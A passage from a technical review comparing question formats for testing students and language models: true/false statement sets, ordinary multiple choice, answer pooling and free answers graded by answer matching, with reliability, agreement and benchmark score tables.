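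A larger set of results from medicine is less favourable. Lahner, Lorwald and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple true-false items*, analysed 37 medical examinations from 2015, which contained 998 sets of four statements and 2,163 ordinary multiple-choice questions. They scored the sets in three ways.

| Format and scoring | Reliability | Items needed for a reliability of 0.8 | Item discrimination | Average score |
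| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.72 | 87 | 0.28 | 73% |
| Set, exact match | 0.70 | 103 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Set, half-point rule | 0.75 | 75 | 0.33 | 66% |
| Set, equal credit for each verdict | 0.75 | 74 | 0.33 | 82% |

With partial credit, sets of true/false statements need fewer items than ordinary multiple choice to reach the same reliability, with 75 sets matching 87 ordinary questions. But it is doubtful that they give more reliability per minute of testing, at least for these examinations. Examinees answer 2.6 to 3.4 statements in the time they take to answer one ordinary question, so 75 sets take as long as 88 to 115 ordinary questions. This comparison is rough, because the timings and reliabilities come from different groups of examinations and the two formats used different medical questions.

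The table also shows that an examination scored by exact match needs over a third more sets than one with partial credit to reach the same reliability. This is because exact match gives a candidate with one error the same score as a candidate with four. Lahner and colleagues recommend the half-point rule, which is about as reliable as equal credit but doesn't push most scores towards the top of the scale.

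In *A brief report on a comparison of six scoring methods*, Tsai and Suen (1993) found no statistically significant differences in reliability or item discrimination among the methods. Couch and colleagues cite this study as evidence that all-or-nothing scoring lowers reliability, but a non-significant difference is not enough to support that claim. Lahner and colleagues' much larger collection of examinations is better evidence for it.

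### Marking "false" or leaving a blank

Cronbach found that students leaned towards "true" more strongly when they had to mark every option than when they marked only the true ones. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* also reports that students who guess tend to answer "true", and that false statements separate strong students from weak ones better than true statements do. Test writers are therefore advised to include more false statements than true ones. This suits people who lean towards "true", but a test with mostly false statements would reward a language model that leans towards "false".

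In Kansas, where children marked only the correct options, Pomplun and Omar found that those who were guessing tended to leave an option blank. Couch and colleagues describe this as contradicting Cronbach, but the two findings are compatible if the instructions change how sure students need to be before accepting an option. Students reject an option by marking it false in the true/false format, but by leaving it blank in the Kansas format. Xu and colleagues found a similar shift in several language models between choosing from a list and answering a separate question about each option.

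When students mark only the correct options, a blank can mean that they judged the option false or that they skipped it, and a letter missing from a model's list is ambiguous in the same way. Hu (1987), in *A Comparative Study of Three Multiple-Answer Test Formats*, gave 334 eighth-graders a reading test in which they marked only the correct options, then the same test with every option to be marked "true", "false" or "don't know". Some of the blanks on the first test were omissions, and the mark-only scores were too high, presumably because an omitted false option counted as a correct rejection. Marking every option also gave significantly higher reliability, but all the students took the mark-only version first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Under three of the seven scoring formulas that Hu tried, scores from marking every option agreed significantly less well with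 the students' standardized reading scores than the mark-only scores did.

The biology students leaned slightly towards "true". On average, they accepted 81% of true statements and 31% of false ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.4 and a cut-off *c* of about −0.2. In Brassil and Couch's model, students favoured patterns with exactly two "true" marks, beyond what the attractiveness of the options explained. A preference for two or more explained the answers less well, which suggests that the lean wasn't simply a liking for the word "true". The examinations mixed sets with one, two and three true statements in roughly equal numbers, so two was a sensible expectation, and the test itself may have caused the lean.

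Couch and colleagues left out sets whose statements were all true or all false, because students in earlier interviews had been reluctant to mark every statement the same way. Other examiners do use such sets. For example, all four statements are false in one sample mathematics question from PISA 2012, the OECD's international school test.

### Which lessons carry over to language models

The main finding from human examinations is that choosing the correct option is poor evidence that a student would reject the others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, which often accepted wrong options even on questions they reliably answered correctly.

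The requirement that every statement be absolutely true or false also applies to language models, since it concerns the answer key rather than the test taker. Couch and colleagues would keep multiple choice for questions whose options exclude one another and for questions that compare acceptable options, such as which of several workable treatments is best. A model's verdicts on statements that share a stem, a passage or a prompt are probably dependent too, and the remedy is again to treat the question as the unit when estimating precision.

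Other findings depend on circumstances that models don't share. No study of students can test this, so what follows is inference.

Time is the clearest difference between testing students and testing language models. Students need extra minutes to answer a set of statements, which may cancel the format's advantage. When the statements are presented jointly, a language model only has to write a few more words, which is usually acceptable to an evaluator. Separate presentation is expensive because it requires repeated calls to the model. Fatigue shouldn't matter either if every question starts a new conversation. A very long prompt can lower accuracy, as Peng and colleagues found with coding transcripts, but this has a different cause from fatigue, and shorter prompts would fix it.

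*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* describes two true/false examinations at a Portuguese medical school that subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Students left more than a third of the answers blank in both. Of the questions they answered, they got about 84% right in immunology and 67% in microbiology. Random guessing loses no points on average under this rule, so a student with even a slight idea of the answer would usually gain by answering. Many evidently preferred not to take the risk. A language model has no grade at stake, and most of those in *Check The Scoreboard* rarely abstained on the easier benchmarks even when wrong picks lost points. Penalties that make students cautious may therefore have little effect on a model, or may affect it only through the wording of the instructions.

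The reliability figures are the least likely to carry over to language models. Reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ as well as on the questions, and a few hundred medical students who followed the same course are a very different group from thirty language models, some of which are versions of one another. The finding that partial credit gives the same reliability with a quarter fewer items may not hold for the models. An evaluator who wants such a figure has to calculate it from the models' verdicts.

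## How does the format compare with ordinary multiple choice and with free answers?

A model can show that it knows which gas makes up most of the atmosphere by picking nitrogen from a list, by judging nitrogen true and the other three options false, or by answering "nitrogen" without seeing any options. These tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that succeeds at one often fails at another.

### Which task is hardest in principle

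Chandak and colleagues compare the tasks by imagining a flawless solver, or oracle, for each. They count one task as at least as hard as another if its oracle can also do the other task. By this standard, judging single answers is harder than multiple choice, because an oracle for judging answers could also pick the right option, but a multiple-choice oracle is only guaranteed to work when one of the options is right.

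Producing an answer can be harder or easier than checking one. If a question has a single right answer, a system that can produce it can check any proposed answer by comparing the two, whereas a system that can only check answers might have to try an enormous number of strings before one passes. But producing an answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows. Chandak and colleagues give the example of naming two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. Any two graphs with different numbers of lines will do, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ can take a lot of work.

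The argument assumes that every answer is definitely right or wrong and that exactly one option is right. If a question asks for the "best" option, a flawless judge might accept two options or none, and then couldn't tell which one the answer key marks as correct. The argument also assumes that the judge sees each option separately, because a model that sees all the options together, with exactly one true, can treat them as a multiple-choice question.

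Results from real models fit the argument. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of different sizes on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The models scored much higher on multiple choice than on separate true-or-false verdicts or free answers. Scores on verdicts and free answers were close, though the smaller models did somewhat worse on verdicts. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to the ceiling on multiple choice, while the 32-billion-parameter models got only about 60% of the free answers right.

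### The same average from different questions

A model can get similar average scores in two formats while succeeding on different questions. To check for this, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest MATH questions freely and graded the answers with a rule-based program. They then measured how well other ways of testing the model reproduced those results question by question. In per-option verification, the model judged each option in a separate prompt, and a question counted as right only if every verdict was right.

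They measured agreement with Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement expected by chance:

π = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*), with *Pₑ* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

Here *Pₒ* is the share of questions on which the two methods agree, and *m* is the average of the accuracies measured with each method. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| How the model is tested | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
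| --- | --- |
| Likeliest option, with only the question in view | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Per-option verification | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek v3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

Per-option verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% or so from answer matching. But a π of 0.43 implies that the two methods gave the same result on only about 72% of the questions. For 1,000 questions, these figures imply roughly the following counts.

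| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every verdict right | 368 | 132 | 500 |
| At least one verdict wrong | 152 | 348 | 500 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Under true/false judging, the model got credit for 132 questions it couldn't answer freely and no credit for 152 that it could. The average is nearly correct because these errors almost cancel, but the format doesn't guarantee that they will. A model with the same knowledge and a stronger tendency to answer "true" would get a lower score. More than a quarter of the results for individual questions are wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to know which questions the model can answer.

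On 85% of the questions where multiple choice and free answers disagreed, the model was right only when it could see the options. Together with the π of 0.26, this implies a multiple-choice score of about 76% and disagreement on about 34% of the questions. Per-option verification reduced the disagreement only to 28%. Its greater advantage was that its remaining errors were split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

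The gap between the two accuracies is also why Chandak and colleagues prefer π to kappa. For a given level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the two accuracies move apart, so it favours a method that misestimates average accuracy. With the figures above, multiple choice would have a kappa of about 0.30.

Answer matching has a built-in advantage in this comparison, because the matcher graded the same responses whose correctness served as the ground truth. Multiple choice and per-option verification both needed new responses, and a model may solve a hard problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A fairer baseline would be the agreement between two free answers to the same question, which would probably be well below 0.97. Mathematics may also put per-option verification at a disadvantage, because judging a proposed number often means solving the problem again. The model then has to solve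 it once for every option, and any of those attempts can go wrong.

### Comparison with human grading

Chandak and colleagues graded answers in ordinary language themselves. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, answered questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, without seeing the options. Two of the researchers compared about 800 responses per benchmark with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators where needed. They judged 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions to be answerable without options and to have one right answer, and the final comparison used only these.

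On both benchmarks, recent language models that graded answers by matching them to a reference agreed with a human grader almost as closely as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, did this well. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and in over 80% of their errors, the strongest of these accepted a wrong answer. Multiple choice and per-option verification had the lowest agreement with the human graders.

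This is good evidence for using free answers wherever a question allows them, but weak evidence against per-option verification. Liu and colleagues mainly use per-option verification for questions that depend on their options, and the filtering removed those questions. Their ReVeL procedure would have turned most of the remaining questions into free-response questions, so the two groups' advice conflicts much less than the π values suggest.

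The filtering also doesn't show that verdicts work well on the excluded questions. Those questions make no sense without their options, so they have no free answers to compare the verdicts with. An evaluator would need another standard, such as having experts question the model about each statement, much as interviewers questioned the biology students.

Answer matching also has limits. Chandak and colleagues note that a question with several right answers needs a reference list of all of them, and that tasks such as translation and proof can't be graded just by matching a reference. Comparing an answer with a reference can also be harder than checking it directly. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a loop, finding a loop in the answer is easy, but showing that the answer has the same structure as the reference graph may not be.

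When Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on both benchmarks, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their result on the list, and then started again or went through the options one by one. Answer matching also seems robust enough. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that vague or padded answers generally didn't raise scores, although one small matcher was far too generous to all answers. Chandak and colleagues still suggest also reporting results from a format with exact grading, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher. Per-option verification could serve as that format just as well as multiple choice.

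### What ReVeL's lower scores show

Every model that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower after ReVeL rewrote the questions. These are GPT-5's results, with the share of each benchmark that ReVeL turned into true/false statements.

| Benchmark | True/false share | Multiple choice | After rewriting | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMMA | 50.3% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.9% | 84.6% | 67.6% | 17.0 |
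| MMMU | 18.2% | 79.2% | 59.5% | 19.8 |
| MME-RealWorld | 12.6% | 57.8% | 42.4% | 15.4 |

The true/false statements can't account for the whole drop on MMMU. Even if GPT-5 had answered all of those questions correctly as multiple choice and incorrectly as true/false, its score would have fallen by only 18.2 points. The drops also don't grow with the share of true/false questions. GPT-5 lost least on EMMA, which has the largest share, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.7 points there, more than on any other benchmark.

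Some of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. If a model can answer 59.5% of MMMU's questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it should score about 70% on multiple choice. Blind guessing could therefore explain about half of GPT-5's drop. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, guessing explains only about 3 of the 17 points. The rest of the drop may come from cues in the options, answering by elimination, faults in the rewriting or the greater difficulty of the new forms. Separating these causes would require scores for each question form before and after rewriting.

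Liu and colleagues also used ReVeL for training. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on questions from the ViRL dataset by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that passes a check. The table shows each model's average over the four benchmarks, first as multiple choice and then as rewritten by ReVeL.

| Training questions | 3B model: multiple choice | 3B model: rewritten | 7B model: multiple choice | 7B model: rewritten |
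| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus ViRL's own open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Multiple choice rewritten by ReVeL | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Models trained on ReVeL's questions scored about six points higher on rewritten questions than the untrained models, and eight to nine points higher than models trained on the original multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice training made both models worse at the rewritten questions, presumably because it rewarded any correct letter, even a guessed one.

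The gain can't be credited to true/false statements, because the training questions included all four of ReVeL's forms and no model was trained on the statements alone. The tests also used the same question forms as the training. On EMMA, where half the questions are true/false, the 3B model rose from 5.7% to 18.6% and the 7B model from 10.2% to 17.1%, a bigger gain for each than on any other benchmark. Adding ViRL's own open questions to the multiple-choice training left both models' EMMA scores close to their starting values.

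This pattern suggests that the models learned something specific to true/false lists. Part of it may be how to return the verdicts in the required form, as with the Japanese bar examination, where Shin's model trained on single statements struggled with whole questions. If so, some of the six points reflect familiarity with the format. Training on lists with one true statement still rewards whole-set guessing.

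### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning on true/false questions, as it can on multiple choice. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* compared short answers, multiple choice and true/false questions on 300 arithmetic problems and 300 deduction problems. Each true/false question proposed one answer, which was right in one version and wrong in another. People also read the models' written working and counted it as right only if every step was correct. The table shows results for three of the five models on the deduction problems.

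| Model | What was right | Short answer | Five options | True statement | False statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Final answer | 82% | 79% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 82% | 74% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Final answer | 54% | 59% | 77% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | 54% | 66% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemma 7B | Final answer | 36% | 39% | 99% | 19% |
| Gemma 7B | Reasoning | 36% | 38% | 31% | 3% |

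GPT-4o rejected 97% of the wrong answers but reasoned correctly in only 68% of those cases. A model can easily reject a false statement for the wrong reason. If a sum comes to 18, a model that miscalculates it as 17 will still correctly reject 54. To accept the true statement, the model normally has to reach 18, unless it tends to answer "true", as Gemma evidently did.

In a converted multiple-choice set, this kind of rejection raises per-statement accuracy more than it raises exact match. But the wrong answers in this experiment were easier to reject than real distractors, because the researchers drew them at random from numbers with the right number of digits or from the other possible answers, whereas a good distractor often comes from a typical mistake. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

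A larger study adds evidence that success in one format carries over poorly to another. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each form. A model solved a question in a given form if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open-weight model, solved only 12.08% of the questions in all four forms. Training on all four raised this to 19.61%, while extra multiple-choice training mainly improved multiple-choice scores.

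The true/false form had only one statement per question, so random guessing would get half of them right, and the study doesn't measure how well a model judges a complete set of answer options. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the rewriting, since human checkers judged that about 8% of the rewrites in a sample didn't preserve the original answer.

### One option at a time against the whole list

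Presenting the options separately has a clear advantage over multiple choice because their order can't influence the answer. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured how much order matters in ordinary multiple choice by rotating the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. On the easier ARC Challenge questions, the figures were 6%, 8% and 30%.

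The models also scored each option from 0 to 100 in its own prompt, and the option with the highest score was taken as the answer. This removed the effect of option order but didn't consistently improve accuracy. Ties were common because most of the models gave scores in multiples of five. On MMLU, a tie-break decided whether the answer was correct on 5% of the questions for Claude and 21% for Llama. On the 78 questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense without the other options, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than in ordinary multiple choice.

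The study doesn't test true/false verdicts, because choosing the option with the highest score is still a form of multiple choice. It does show that removing the effect of option order is not the same as measuring knowledge more accurately. Showing that separate verdicts are better would require evidence that they do both.

### Several questions, one list of options

Answer pooling is another way to make existing multiple-choice questions harder while still grading them exactly. It takes several questions about the same passage, image or topic, puts all their options into one shuffled list, and asks the model to match each question with its answer without using any option twice. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which proposed the method in September 2026, typically groups five questions with four options each, for a list of 20 options. The method needs no new questions or labels, and a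 program can check the matches against the original answer key.

Eighteen models took pooled versions of eight benchmarks, though only two took all eight. Every model scored lower on the pooled versions than on the same questions in ordinary multiple-choice form. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about one point. The study's term for the difference between the two scores is "elimination credit", the part of a multiple-choice score that comes from having only a few options to rule out.

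The difficulty comes from having more plausible options, not from the length of the list. To test this, the researchers kept the prompts and list lengths but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. All the text models then did at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice.

The study underestimates the chance of guessing correctly. Randomly assigning 20 options to five questions gets all five right about once in 1.9 million tries, compared with once in 1,024 for five separate four-option questions. But a guesser can often tell which options belong to which question, since a question about a date needs a date. On QuALITY, 82% to 97% of the models' picks were among the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random picks. A guesser who could always identify the original four options would have the same one in 1,024 chance as with separate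 questions.

For questions that ask for the "best" answer, pooling is safer than true/false statements because the keyed option only has to be better than the others on the list. But pooling adds the risk that an option from another question also fits. When three models checked the QuALITY lists, at least two named another acceptable option for 7.5% of the questions.

Like ordinary multiple choice, pooling can't show which other options a model would accept. It also needs groups of related questions, which some benchmarks lack.

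### Do the verdicts rank or separate models better?

Changing the format can change which model scores higher. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison, the GPT models tended to rise when the format changed from multiple choice to free answers, while several open-weight models fell. With pooling, model rankings stayed close to those from multiple choice on text benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, but changed more on images and video, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. On QuALITY, for example, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in multiple choice but trailed it by 2 after pooling.

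The closest evidence on how models rank on true/false statements comes from ReVeL's results on EMMA. In multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 49.2%, ahead of GPT-5 mini with 42.8% and GPT-5 with 42.0%. On the rewritten questions, GPT-5 led with 36.0%, followed by GPT-5 mini with 35.0% and Gemini with 33.6%. Half of the questions became true/false statements, but without separate scores for them, it is unclear whether they caused the change in ranking. *Check The Scoreboard* also found that elimination scoring reorders some models, though the models had to list the wrong options rather than judge each option.

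There is even less evidence on item discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. In *EduArt*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) gave 12 models 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores on that question and their total scores. The average was 0.608 for multiple choice with one right answer, but only 0.245 for the 83 sets of true/false statements, the lowest of the seven formats. Of those sets, 24 had correlations below 0.1, which is almost no discrimination.

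Spinaci and colleagues attribute this result to their scoring, which gives credit for each correct statement, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also gave partial credit on questions with several right answers, which averaged 0.471, and in Lahner and colleagues' medical examinations partial credit gave slightly higher item discrimination than exact match. Guessing may matter more, since a model that guesses has an even chance of being right on each statement.

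The comparison also favours multiple choice because those questions made up 42% of the test, which gave them a large influence on the total with which every question was compared. The formats covered different questions, and the true/false sets were all in Italian, while more than half of the multiple-choice questions were in English. Multiple choice has a high average mostly because it separates weak models from capable ones, and the top five models scored too close together on it to rank with confidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest multiple-choice score, 96.5%, but scored 58.7% on the true/false sets, so those sets reveal a weakness in knowledge or in handling the format that multiple choice misses.

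*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports a smaller gap on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. Models averaged about 94% on questions with one right answer, 88% on those with several, and 87.5% on true/false questions, where guessing is easiest. Each format had only 32 questions, and again the questions differed between formats.

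No published study appears to have compared item discrimination between ordinary multiple-choice questions and the same questions converted into sets of true-or-false verdicts. The only published ranking based on verdicts alone appears to be Chandak and colleagues' comparison of model sizes within the Qwen family. Anyone who mainly wants to separate models more finely could keep the multiple-choice questions and analyse the models' wrong picks, as Fei and colleagues did, which takes less work.

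### Which format suits which question

The costs below are for one question with *k* options, except where the table says otherwise.

| Format | Best suited to | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Questions that ask for the best of several acceptable options | One call, graded by rule | Rewards elimination and guessing |
| True/false, all statements together | Questions that need their options and may have several right ones | One call, graded by rule | A model can infer how many statements are true |
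| True/false, one statement at a time | Finding out which individual claims a model accepts | *k* calls, graded by rule | Depends heavily on the model's lean towards "true" or "false" |
| Answer pooling | Groups of related questions that have become too easy | One long call per group, graded by rule | An option may also fit another question |
| Free answer, graded by rule | Questions with a number, name or date as the answer | One call, plus a list of accepted wordings | Rejects correct answers in unexpected wordings |
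| Free answer with answer matching | Questions with one right answer that takes a phrase or sentence | One call and a short grading call | Leaves out questions that need their options |
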